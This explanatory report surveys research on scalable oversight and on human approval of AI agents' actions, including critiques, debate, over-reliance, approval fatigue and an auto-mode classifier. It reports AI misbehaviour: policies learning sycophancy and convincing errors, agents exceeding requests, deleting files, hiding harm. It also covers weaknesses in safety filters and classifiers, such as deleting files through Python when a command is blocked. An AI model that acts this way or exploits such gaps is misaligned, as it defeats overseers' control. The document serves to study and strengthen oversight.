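| Explanation | How developers could test it | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model mispredicts evaluators | Ask similar evaluators to judge the policy's latest outputs and see whether they reject what the reward model scores highly | Fresh labels, or more information for the reward model |
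| The evaluator makes a mistake | Give a random half of the evaluators more time or the missing records and compare their judgements | More time, better evidence or more expertise |
| The user wants something other than accuracy | Tell her what is inaccurate and see whether she still prefers the answer | A separate standard for accuracy |

In the reading task, evaluators had a reason to want accuracy because they earned more for correct judgements. They still mistakenly accepted more wrong answers after the policy's training. The reward models contributed by rewarding arguments they could not check. In Williams and colleagues' booking task, the simulated user wanted a ticket and lacked the information to know that she had none. In their therapy conversations, some users wanted encouragement, and seeing more of the policy's work would not have changed their ratings.

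The GPT-4o episode is harder to classify. When a person gives a thumbs up to praise for a bad business plan, the rating doesn't show whether they believed the praise or knew it was exaggerated and enjoyed it anyway.

People may also lack a firm preference to report. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped the texts people had chosen for the ones they had rejected, and people failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often form a preference on the spot, using cues from how a question is presented. A second answer may therefore differ from the first because the presentation changed, so a developer who tests for any of the three explanations should keep the wording and layout the same.

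The usual accuracy tests for reward models may not reveal bad labels either. Wu corrupted a growing share of the labels used to train reward models. The reward signal fell to half its strength only after one-sixth to one-third of the labels were wrong, and even then the models' accuracy on standard comparisons had barely changed.

If a user knows that an answer is inaccurate and still prefers it, more time or information won't make her ratings reflect accuracy any better. The developer then has to decide whose standard the intended reward should follow. OpenAI's written rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, and the company withdrew the GPT-4o update even though users in its trial had seemed to like it.

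## Can AI assistance make up for missing time and knowledge?

When evaluators approve wrong work because they lack time or expertise, developers can have another AI system help them, an approach researchers call *scalable oversight*. This help usually takes one of three forms, and each gives the evaluator a different task.

In a *critique*, a model describes a possible flaw, and the evaluator checks whether it is real. A critique of the shop's payment fix might be that the code checks for an existing charge on one line and creates a new one twelve lines later, so two payments arriving at the same instant can both get through. The engineer can test that in a few minutes.

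In a *debate*, two models argue for opposing answers and the evaluator picks one. She still has to recognize which claims are sound after the other side has replied, even though she doesn't have to find the flaw herself.

*Decomposition* splits a judgement into smaller ones. For example, one engineer might check the code that looks for an existing charge, and another the code that creates a new one. The smaller judgements are easier to make, but they are only useful if together they cover everything that matters. Here, both pieces of code could be correct while the fault lies in what happens between the two steps.

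### Testing help on people who know less

Researchers can test whether AI assistance works only if they know the right answers, which are hard to get for work that people can't judge. In *sandwiching*, which Cotra proposed in 2021, people who lack experts' knowledge or time do tasks that experts can grade. The approach gets its name because the AI system's ability falls between that of the two groups. If assistance brings the non-experts' answers closer to the experts', it may also work when no expert is available.

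*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) mentions cutting people's time and hiring people without expertise as two ways to create the difference in ability. At the shop, a junior engineer with ten minutes and a critic could review the fix, and a payments specialist with a week could grade her verdict.

Early results were encouraging. In a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, people working with a model did better on two sets of multiple-choice questions than the people or the model did alone (cited in McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*).

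### Critiques of summaries

Saunders and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained a language model to criticize answers to questions about a text. In their main experiment, people received a passage of several pages and an answer that summarized some aspect of it, then listed as many flaws in the answer as they could, with no time limit. Those who had the model's help also saw up to eight of its critiques and could adopt any of them with a click.

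Some of the answers contained a flaw that another person had planted and tried to hide. People found it 27% of the time without AI help and 45% with it. The share of their criticisms that the answer's author considered valid hardly changed (73% without help and 71% with it), so they weren't just accepting every suggestion.

An earlier trial in the same project recorded how long people took. The last column divides the time by the number of criticisms.

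| Model critiques shown | Minutes per answer | Criticisms per answer | Minutes per criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 | 0.74 | 8.5 |
| Four | 5.82 | 1.06 | 5.5 |
| Eight | 6.26 | 1.31 | 4.8 |

People spent about as long on each answer with the model's critiques as without them, but found more to criticize. Everyone had the passage, so the critiques pointed out problems that people could have found by reading more carefully, rather than supplying missing information. The experiment did not test the model alone on the planted flaws. In a separate comparison, evaluators rated the model's critiques as helpful less often than critiques written by people.

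The results were weaker for preference comparisons. Saunders and colleagues first tried giving people critiques while they compared two answers. The comparisons became faster, but any improvement in accuracy from the model's critiques was too small to distinguish from noise. Critiques written by people did improve accuracy, so the model's critiques were probably not good enough.

### Critiques of code

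By 2024, models were better critics than many of the people they were meant to help. McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to find errors in code. To produce code with known errors, contractors took programs that ChatGPT had written, inserted subtle bugs, and described each one.

Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in the programming language, then reviewed the programs. They could run the code and took a median of about 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT still caught many more of the inserted bugs than they did. The researchers attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge, such as not knowing a particular software library. A critic can therefore supply knowledge that a reviewer lacks as well as point out what the reviewer overlooked.

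In another test, contractors began with CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit or delete them. Their reviews were more thorough than those of contractors working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's. The contractors improved CriticGPT's reviews mostly by removing mistakes. The combined reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, but more than those of contractors working alone. The study measured the quality of reviews and did not show that CriticGPT's help made contractors faster.

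OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that an evaluator had rated as flawless. When the critic reported a problem, people who saw its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second evaluator gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Some of this difference comes from selection, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem.

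Most of the programs were short, and none had more than one file, so these results may not apply to the shop's 1,800 changed lines. McAleese and colleagues did not train a policy on the assisted judgements. They warn that critics could remove some human biases from the labels but add consistent biases of their own, which a policy could learn to exploit.

### Debate when the judge can't see the evidence

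Critiques helped people who already had the passage or the code. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) studied judges who had to choose between two answers to a question about a short story they were not allowed to read. Two copies of a language model could read the story, and each argued for one of the answers over three rounds. Both could quote the story, and software marked a quote as verified only if it matched the text.

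The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which one model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. They also tested judges who saw only the question and the two answers.

| Help for the judge | Human judges' accuracy | Language model judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

In earlier research, people who could read the stories answered about 89% of such questions correctly, so debate supplied nearly all the information that the judges lacked. Debate may also have saved time, since the arguments could total at most 900 words and a typical story was several times longer, but the researchers did not compare how long each took to read. A language model that read the story scored 92.5% by itself. An evaluator who could trust that model would do better to ask it for the answer, but debate is meant for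 cases where she can't trust it.

Khan and colleagues then tried to make the arguments more persuasive by generating several and keeping the one most likely to convince a judge. For some models, they also used critiques to revise the argument. With language models as judges, more persuasive arguments increased accuracy in debates but reduced it in consultancies. Wen and colleagues' reading task resembled a consultancy, since people heard from only one policy, which defended its own choice, and its errors became more convincing with training. In a debate, a persuasive false argument also faces a persuasive reply. But Khan and colleagues did not train the debaters with reinforcement learning, so they did not test debate under stronger pressure to win.

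The method also relied on verified quotes. Without them, a model defending the wrong answer could have invented a different story, and the judge could not have noticed. When human judges chose wrongly, it was most often because the model defending the right answer had picked weak quotes. At the shop, log lines or test results could serve as verified evidence, but only for events that somebody had recorded.

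More recent research supports debate, with reservations. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), researchers recorded what judges believed before each debate to separate its effect from what they already knew. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), but judges still got many answers wrong. The paper also reports a benefit on related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this increase was not statistically significant (p = 1.0).

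*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses debate to produce training rewards. The judge sees the problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument. The paper also describes a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, who tested four kinds of oversight as games between a weaker overseer and a stronger system. Debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in ability, but all four kinds became less reliable as the stronger system improved.

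### Giving people the cases where the AI is unsure

If an assistant is more accurate than the people it helps, they can easily make its answers worse. One solution is to ask people only about cases the AI is likely to get wrong. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model. Raters judged whether each sentence was accurate.

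The researchers built an AI rater that searched the web, collected quotes and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They used the share of valid runs that agreed with this verdict as the AI's confidence. Overall, the AI was right 87.7% of the time. Individual people were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among several people was right 80.6% of the time.

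The AI was much less reliable on the 280 sentences for which its confidence was 62% or lower. On these, it was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Letting people decide only these sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain was small because the sentences made up only 14.6% of the total:

0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new sentences.

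#### What should the assistant show?

The researchers then gave different groups of raters different parts of the AI's work on these uncertain sentences. The table shows how often individual raters were right when the AI's verdict was correct and when it was wrong.

| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
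| Evidence, reasoning and the AI's verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| Two opposing cases, as in a one-round debate | No significant change | No significant change |

The third row shows *over-reliance*, in which people follow an assistant into mistakes they would have avoided alone. The assistant's verdict helped a great deal when it was correct, but the harm on other sentences cancelled out the benefit. Evidence without a verdict helped on the sentences where the verdict was correct and did no measurable harm on the others. It was the only kind of help that significantly improved overall accuracy.

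The debate condition was a weak test. The model had not been trained to argue both sides, and raters had to read at least twice as much text as in any other condition, which may have led many of them to ignore it.

In a later round, several people rated each uncertain sentence with the help of evidence. Their majority verdict was right 84.5% of the time, which raised the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%. Evidence may not account for all of the improvement, because many of these raters had practised in earlier rounds. They also spent longer on each rating, about 4.1 minutes compared with 2.4 in the first round. People without help may also have slowed down in later rounds, so it's unclear whether evidence added time, but there is no sign in these figures that it saved any.

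By the final round, practice had raised the accuracy of individual raters working without help from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. Evidence no longer significantly improved accuracy on the uncertain sentences, and showing raters the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than having no help. Assistance that helps beginners can therefore make people who have learned the task less accurate.

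### When help removes useful disagreement

A larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), found less benefit. In it, 416 people made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 problems, such as recognizing a deceptive answer or an unsafe plan by an AI agent. Three people judged each problem, and their most common answer counted as the group's verdict.

People and AI were about equally accurate but made different mistakes. Without help, people were right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. Someone who could always tell which of the two to believe would be right 78.0% of the time.

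In one form of help, Sonnet suggested up to three answers with a short reason for each. The suggestions appeared in random order, without Sonnet's ranking or confidence, to discourage people from simply following its top-ranked answer. The table gives the results per 1,000 problems.

| | People right without help | People right with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 653 problems that Sonnet got right | 498 | 546 |
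| 347 problems that Sonnet got wrong | 127 | 71 |
| All 1,000 problems | 625 | 617 |

Total accuracy barely changed, but people corrected 44% fewer of Sonnet's errors, and those corrections were their main contribution to the combined system. Even with perfect knowledge of whom to believe, the combined accuracy would now be at most 72.4%. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another suggestion was right, people seldom chose the right one. In one set of problems about deception, they chose it only 11% of the time.

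Shi and colleagues also tested decomposition. Gemini divided each problem into smaller questions and answered each one several times. If most of its answers to a question agreed, it filled in that answer for the person to accept or edit; otherwise it left the question blank. It then combined all the answers into a final response for the person to review.

With this help, people were right 64.5% of the time, about two points more than without help and one point more than Gemini alone. But on the problems Gemini got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Decomposition should let people contribute knowledge the model lacks, but they mostly reviewed Gemini's work instead. On questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the answers.

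Neither form of help reliably supplied missing information, because the assistants could not search the web. On one set of factual questions, Sonnet's suggestions reduced people's accuracy by 26 points. People who took much longer with help were not consistently more accurate.

Dividing problems between people and AI by confidence also failed to repeat DeepMind's success. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and rating methods. Even with the best rule for each combination, the combined answers were on average 0.3 points less accurate than those from the better of the two, people or AI, alone. The method depends on the AI being unsure when it is wrong, but the models in this study were often confidently wrong.

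The groups with and without help may have differed in other ways, and the researchers caution that their comparison does not establish what caused the change. They suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them advice, but have not tested this on these problems.

### Does the evaluator end up trusting the assistant?

These results support a general objection to AI assistance. An evaluator who can't judge a policy's work may also be unable to judge an assistant's claims about it. If she accepts those claims anyway, her label records the assistant's judgment instead of her own. Her review then provides little protection, especially if the assistant and the policy are similar models that miss the same errors.

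People are not good at noticing when an assistant deserves less trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people difficult two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then had them discuss five of the questions with a language model. They instructed some models to always argue for the right answer and others to always argue for the wrong one.

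When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the reliable model 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without this feedback, they went along with the reliable model 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%. Evaluators usually get no such feedback, because developers ask for their judgement when nobody has the correct answer. The experiment was a hard test, since people knew little about the questions and each model argued without an opponent or verified evidence.

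Checking a specific claim about a flaw can be much easier than finding the flaw. Saunders and colleagues illustrate this with a logic puzzle. A solution sets each variable to true or false, and it is correct only if it satisfies every clause in a long list. An evaluator has to check the whole list to confirm a solution, but if a critic names one clause that the solution violates, she can reject it after checking that clause alone. She doesn't need to trust the critic or know how to solve the puzzle.

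Using a critic works well for rejecting bad answers but not for accepting good ones. If the critic finds nothing wrong, the evaluator must either check the whole list or trust that the critic would have found a violation. The critic's failure to find a problem is weak evidence that the answer is right. Saunders and colleagues found that models could sometimes recognize a bad answer without being able to explain what was wrong with it, and they saw no clear sign that this gap shrank as models got larger.

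For AI assistance to make up for missing time and knowledge, the evaluator must also be able to check its claims independently. The engineer can test a critique about simultaneous charges by running two payments at once. But if the critique concerns a setting at the payment company that she can't access, she has to trust the critic. DeepMind's results are consistent with this, since quotes that raters could check were more useful than a verdict they could only accept or reject.

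Developers can measure how much the engineer relies on trust in the assistant by mixing in some critiques they know to be false. If she rejects nearly all of these and still confirms the true ones, she is checking the claims. If she accepts most of both, developers would learn about as much by asking the assistant directly.

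## What happens when people must approve the actions of deployed agents?

An evaluator can take her time over a critic's claim, but a user has a reason to answer a deployed agent's request for permission quickly, because the agent may stop working until she does. Such requests are common. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 asked users to approve actions while the agent was working.

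A permission prompt typically shows the proposed action and lets the user allow it, refuse it, or allow all similar actions from then on. To choose well, she needs to know what the action will change or send, whether she could undo it, and whether it is part of what she asked for, but the prompt often contains none of this.

### What a command leaves out

Coding agents often ask for permission to run a command, and a short command can start a long program. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`. It looks routine, but a user who approves it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

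Suppose the assistant at the online shop asks to run `python3 fix_orders.py`. The approval prompt shows the engineer only the name of the file, but the script might delete every payment that has the same customer and amount as another, including payments by customers who deliberately bought the same thing twice. To find this out, she would have to open the script, check which database it connects to and work out which records it would match.

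Longer commands can be just as hard to judge. In another of the researchers' examples, a user asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt shows a line of shell code that checks whether the file exists, edits it and searches the result. The user approves it and tells Codex not to ask again about `sed -i`, a command that edits files directly. This choice can also authorize later edits to other files.

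Some effects don't appear in the command or in the agent's own code. A command that builds a program can run a malicious script, hidden in a third-party component, that copies the user's login keys. Automatic filters that look for dangerous wording have a similar weakness. If a filter blocks the usual command for deleting files, the agent can delete them with a line of Python instead.

### What 290 incident reports show

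Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that had not been shown to cause harm.

User review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not give enough information for a good decision. Six reports involved both. Mistakes by the model contributed to 168 reports and failures in the product's safeguards to 218, so many reports had several causes.

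The counts can't show how often approval fails, because nobody knows how many approvals went well or how many failures went unreported. But they show how uninformative prompts and automatic approval can be connected. Users who learn nothing from prompts have little reason to keep answering them, and the researchers conclude that frequent, opaque requests push people to allow everything. One user turned off a safeguard against deletion so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

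Zhong and colleagues propose showing people the effects of commands instead of the commands themselves. Their file system, YoloFS, lets a command run but keeps its changes separate until the user accepts or discards them. It still asks before the agent opens sensitive files, because no one can undo a leak. In 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as those without it (99%) and needed less input from the user.

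At the shop, YoloFS would protect files on the engineer's computer, but it could not undo changes that a command had already made to payment records on a remote server. The engineer would also have to spot any bad change in the final list.

### Who reads the prompts?

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Respondents could choose more than one description of how they handled these requests.

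| How respondents handle requests | Share |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check the file they name | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

About 77% of people looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% did so for unexpected requests. But a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent to save time.

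Developers who carefully review the code their agents write may still approve the agents' actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about both. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 67% of the other developers, and the difference was not statistically significant.

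Even a careful code review would not show that an agent had read a file of passwords, and only 20% of the developers kept or checked a log of their agents' actions.

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review actions more closely. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't know of one. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who delegate more may both see more problems and face more prompts, so the difference doesn't show that learning about incidents makes people careless.

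Both surveys used volunteers and relied on what people said about themselves. People who click through prompts may not realize how little they read, so actual scrutiny could be lower than reported.

### How many dangerous commands do people catch?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Anthropic sees these high rates as a sign of *approval fatigue*, in which people scrutinize requests less when they must approve many of them.

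A high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue by itself. If only one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of individual requests. This suggests that people do object when they have something substantial to judge, although plans also give them more to disagree with.

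A better test is to show people a command they should refuse. Anthropic hired a research vendor to do this with 1,053 paid testers, who used Claude Code in a test environment. They knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, and the rest approved it.

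Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a language model approves or blocks actions in place of the user.

| Who blocked the command | Commands |
|---|---|
| Both the tester and auto mode | 137 |
| Auto mode only | 800 |
| The tester only | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands. Adding the human testers' decisions would have raised this to only 89.6%.

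Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop fits approval fatigue, but fatigue within a session can't explain most of the failures, because they missed about 83% of the commands even early on. They may have formed the habit of approving in earlier work, or may not have understood the commands.

The testers also had less to lose than an engineer working on her own payment system, so they may have been less careful. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results when it announced that auto mode would become the default on several plans. An independent experiment with developers working on their own projects would provide stronger evidence.

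### How auto mode decides

Auto mode lets the agent read files without a check, and also edit those inside the project, where users can review changes through version control. Most other actions go to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block them. Its first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it decides to block the action, a second stage reasons through the same information before making the final decision.

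The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic left these out so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to approve an action. This avoids one weakness of human reviewers, who can find a confident explanation convincing.

Anthropic tested an early version on three sets of actions.

| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
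|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents | Wrongly blocked 8.5% | Wrongly blocked 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the request | Missed 6.6% | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed 1.8% | Missed 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the unnecessary blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure represents about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

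In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the shared history of the code. Users have an advantage here because they know what they meant, but only if they read the approval prompt.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The results also depend on a language model's grading of the harm.

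Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. In an earlier account, it acknowledged that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who checks every action. Whether auto mode improves safety depends on how carefully the user would otherwise have read the approval prompts.

### Why experienced users approve more and interrupt more

In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, experienced users approve everything automatically more often than new users do, but they also interrupt more often. Anthropic reports that new users approve everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and Blockchain News reports that the figure is over 40% by about 750 sessions. Interruptions rise from about 5% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages) to about 9%.

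The two are consistent because a user can correct an agent either by refusing an action when prompted or by interrupting. Suppose the shop's assistant goes wrong in 9 out of every 100 turns. A new user who answers every prompt might catch four errors by refusing an action and five by interrupting. An experienced user who has turned the prompts off has nothing to refuse, so she must interrupt nine times to make the same corrections.

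Experience may also help people notice when an agent is going wrong, but the figures are also consistent with other explanations. People who reach 750 sessions may have been different from the start, and they may give the agent harder work. Anthropic says part of the change may also come from people adjusting the default settings to suit themselves.

More interruptions do not necessarily mean better protection, because developers often interrupt an agent to steer its work. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task and 51% because it had changed more than they asked, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Steering can usually wait a few seconds. A harmful command has to be stopped before it finishes, and a database command can finish before anyone has read it.

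### Can people make the decisions in advance?

Standing rules could reduce the number of approval prompts while keeping users in control. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who did not work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks, and the other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond them.

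One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on the actions that an automated reviewer passed to them. A third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

| Method | Overreaching actions blocked | Prompts per person | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
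| Individual approval | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automated review | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| User-written rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

User-written rules gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than individual approval (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap between rules and automated review was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Including the time spent writing rules, the rules group took less time than the individual-approval group, but the difference was too uncertain to count as real.

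The rules did little because people set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which sent 199 of the group's 245 overreaching actions back to them as prompts. They approved 133 of these (67%), compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action individually.

Some of that difference could come from cautious people choosing "never", which left less cautious people to answer the prompts. But this can't explain all of it, because 60% of all overreaching actions went ahead in the rules group, even counting those blocked by "never". Yan did not establish why people approved more. They may have felt that their rules had already dealt with the worst risks.

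The automated reviewer flagged all seven overreaching actions but could only refer them to the user, who approved them 46% of the time. It also flagged three of the 11 necessary actions, so blocking everything it flagged would have stopped those three along with all the overreach. Anthropic's auto mode can block an action without asking the user, which helps explain why it did so much better than people in Anthropic's own test.

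The experiment probably overstates how often people made a mistake. An action counted as overreach if the task didn't call for it, but someone might have been happy to buy a lounge pass. The assistant also spent no real money. Everyone recruited in the later stage went into the rules group, so the groups were not fully randomized. Still, people approved many actions they had not requested, even though the prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount or recipient.

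### Does approving an agent's work erode the skill to judge it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) is a position paper that draws on earlier research and reports no new experiment. Its argument builds on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that operators get less practice as machines do more of the work, but must still take over in the rare and difficult cases the machines can't handle.

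Mitchell and colleagues consider a user who once wrote code but now mostly approves an agent's code. She gets less practice at finding evidence and weighing alternatives, and she loses track of how the system works. Because most of the agent's requests are harmless, she learns to judge them quickly and has trouble switching to careful thinking when one is not. Beginners may never develop the skills needed to notice a mistake.

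The researchers also describe a feedback loop in which a policy trained on tired users' approvals may learn to write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, making the next user less careful. The gap between human approval and the intended reward could then keep growing.

Some parts of this argument have more support than others. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers and found that they relied on shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do exactly what its plan describes. Much of the evidence that people lose skill comes from other settings, including older forms of automation and essay writing with a language model. The full feedback loop is a prediction, and the paper cites no measurements of it in deployed agents.

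Fatigue and skill loss also need different evidence. The testers in Anthropic's experiment became less likely to catch a dangerous command as a session went on, but this doesn't establish skill loss, because a night's sleep might have restored their attention. To detect skill loss, researchers could test how well engineers find known faults in programs without AI help, repeat the test after six months, and compare the results with those of engineers who had used agents less.

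#### Objections and remedies

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorize as they happen. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust. The second reply is less convincing because those changes could also make agents easier to oversee.

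The researchers agree that better explanations and logs are necessary, but dispute another objection, that these will solve the problem. They argue that a person with weaker judgement will also be worse at using an explanation, and may accept a wrong one. Better tools also can't give her a rest or restore skills she no longer practises.

The paper therefore recommends changes to both software and working conditions. The software could ask users to record their own view before it shows them the agent's recommendation. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate the work and have people regularly do their usual tasks without AI. They could also plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. At the shop, an engineer who missed several planted errors in an afternoon could hand the reviewing to a colleague.

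The researchers acknowledge that monitoring reviewers has its own risks. An employer could use the results to judge people's performance, and reviewers could learn to score well without reviewing any better. For example, if the employer tracks how long reviewers spend on each prompt, reviewers can wait before clicking.

### When harm stays hidden

People can respond to a missed action only after somebody discovers it. Among the reports in Zhong and colleagues' study that showed when users noticed the harm, users noticed it immediately in 83%, later in 10%, and not at all in 8%, where a security researcher reported the problem. These figures probably understate how often discovery is slow, because public reports can't include harm that nobody has noticed.

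In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Of the reports that showed whether recovery was possible, 40% described at least some permanent loss.

People may not discover an agent's action until months later. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed files in a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government in September. By the time either knew, it was too late to prevent the access by refusing permission.

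### What EU law requires of overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. As appropriate, an overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected behaviour
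- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop the system safely.

A permission prompt with a "refuse" button helps with the last two, but it does little for the others if it shows only a command. Some actions also can't be reversed, such as sending a message that someone has already read. Mitchell and colleagues criticize governance frameworks for describing what overseers must do without addressing whether they can realistically do it at each decision. Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts supports this concern, since the testers could refuse every dangerous command but approved most of them.

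Article 14 covers only systems the Act classifies as high-risk, so it probably wouldn't cover the shop's coding assistant. It would generally cover an agent that ranked job applicants or decided who could get a loan.

The duty is now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It was due to take effect for many high-risk systems in August 2026, but amendments that entered into force on 27 July postponed it, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

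## Where should scarce human attention go?

People can't label everything a policy does in training or approve every action it takes in use, so developers have to choose what people look at. Developers want the labels that will improve the policy most during training, and they want people to review the actions in use where they are most likely to prevent harm.

### Which behaviour should people label?

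Developers can randomly choose which behaviour to label. Researchers have tried to choose better using three signals: how uncertain the reward model is, how much a label would change the policy, and whether the policy is still improving. None of the three studies below reports feedback from real people. They measure how informative a label is, but not how hard it is to give.

#### Uncertainty

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter language model. The policy wrote sixteen answers to each request. The reward model included 100 small networks that each predicted how likely an evaluator was to choose one answer over another. The evaluator then compared the two answers on which these predictions varied most.

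Choosing the pair with the highest variance differs from choosing the pair closest to a tie. If all 100 networks predict a 50% chance for each answer, the variance is zero, and another label would probably confirm the tie. If half of them predict 10% and half predict 90%, the average is also 50%, but the variance is 0.16, and a label would show which half is closer to the truth.

With fewer than 20,000 choices, the method matched a standard one that used 200,000 choices collected in advance. Choosing pairs well accounts for only part of this gain, because the method also updated the policy and the reward model after every 64 choices. A version that did this with randomly chosen pairs also beat the standard method. The paper's claim that a million choices could match a billion extrapolates far beyond the data.

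The same reward model, trained on real human choices, simulated the evaluator and scored the final policies, so a policy that exploited the model's mistakes would still have scored well. If real evaluators can't see a fault, their split votes would train all 100 networks to predict a tie, and the method would stop selecting comparisons that involve that fault. Ye and Benton found no benefit from selecting by uncertainty rather than at random.

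#### Effect on the policy

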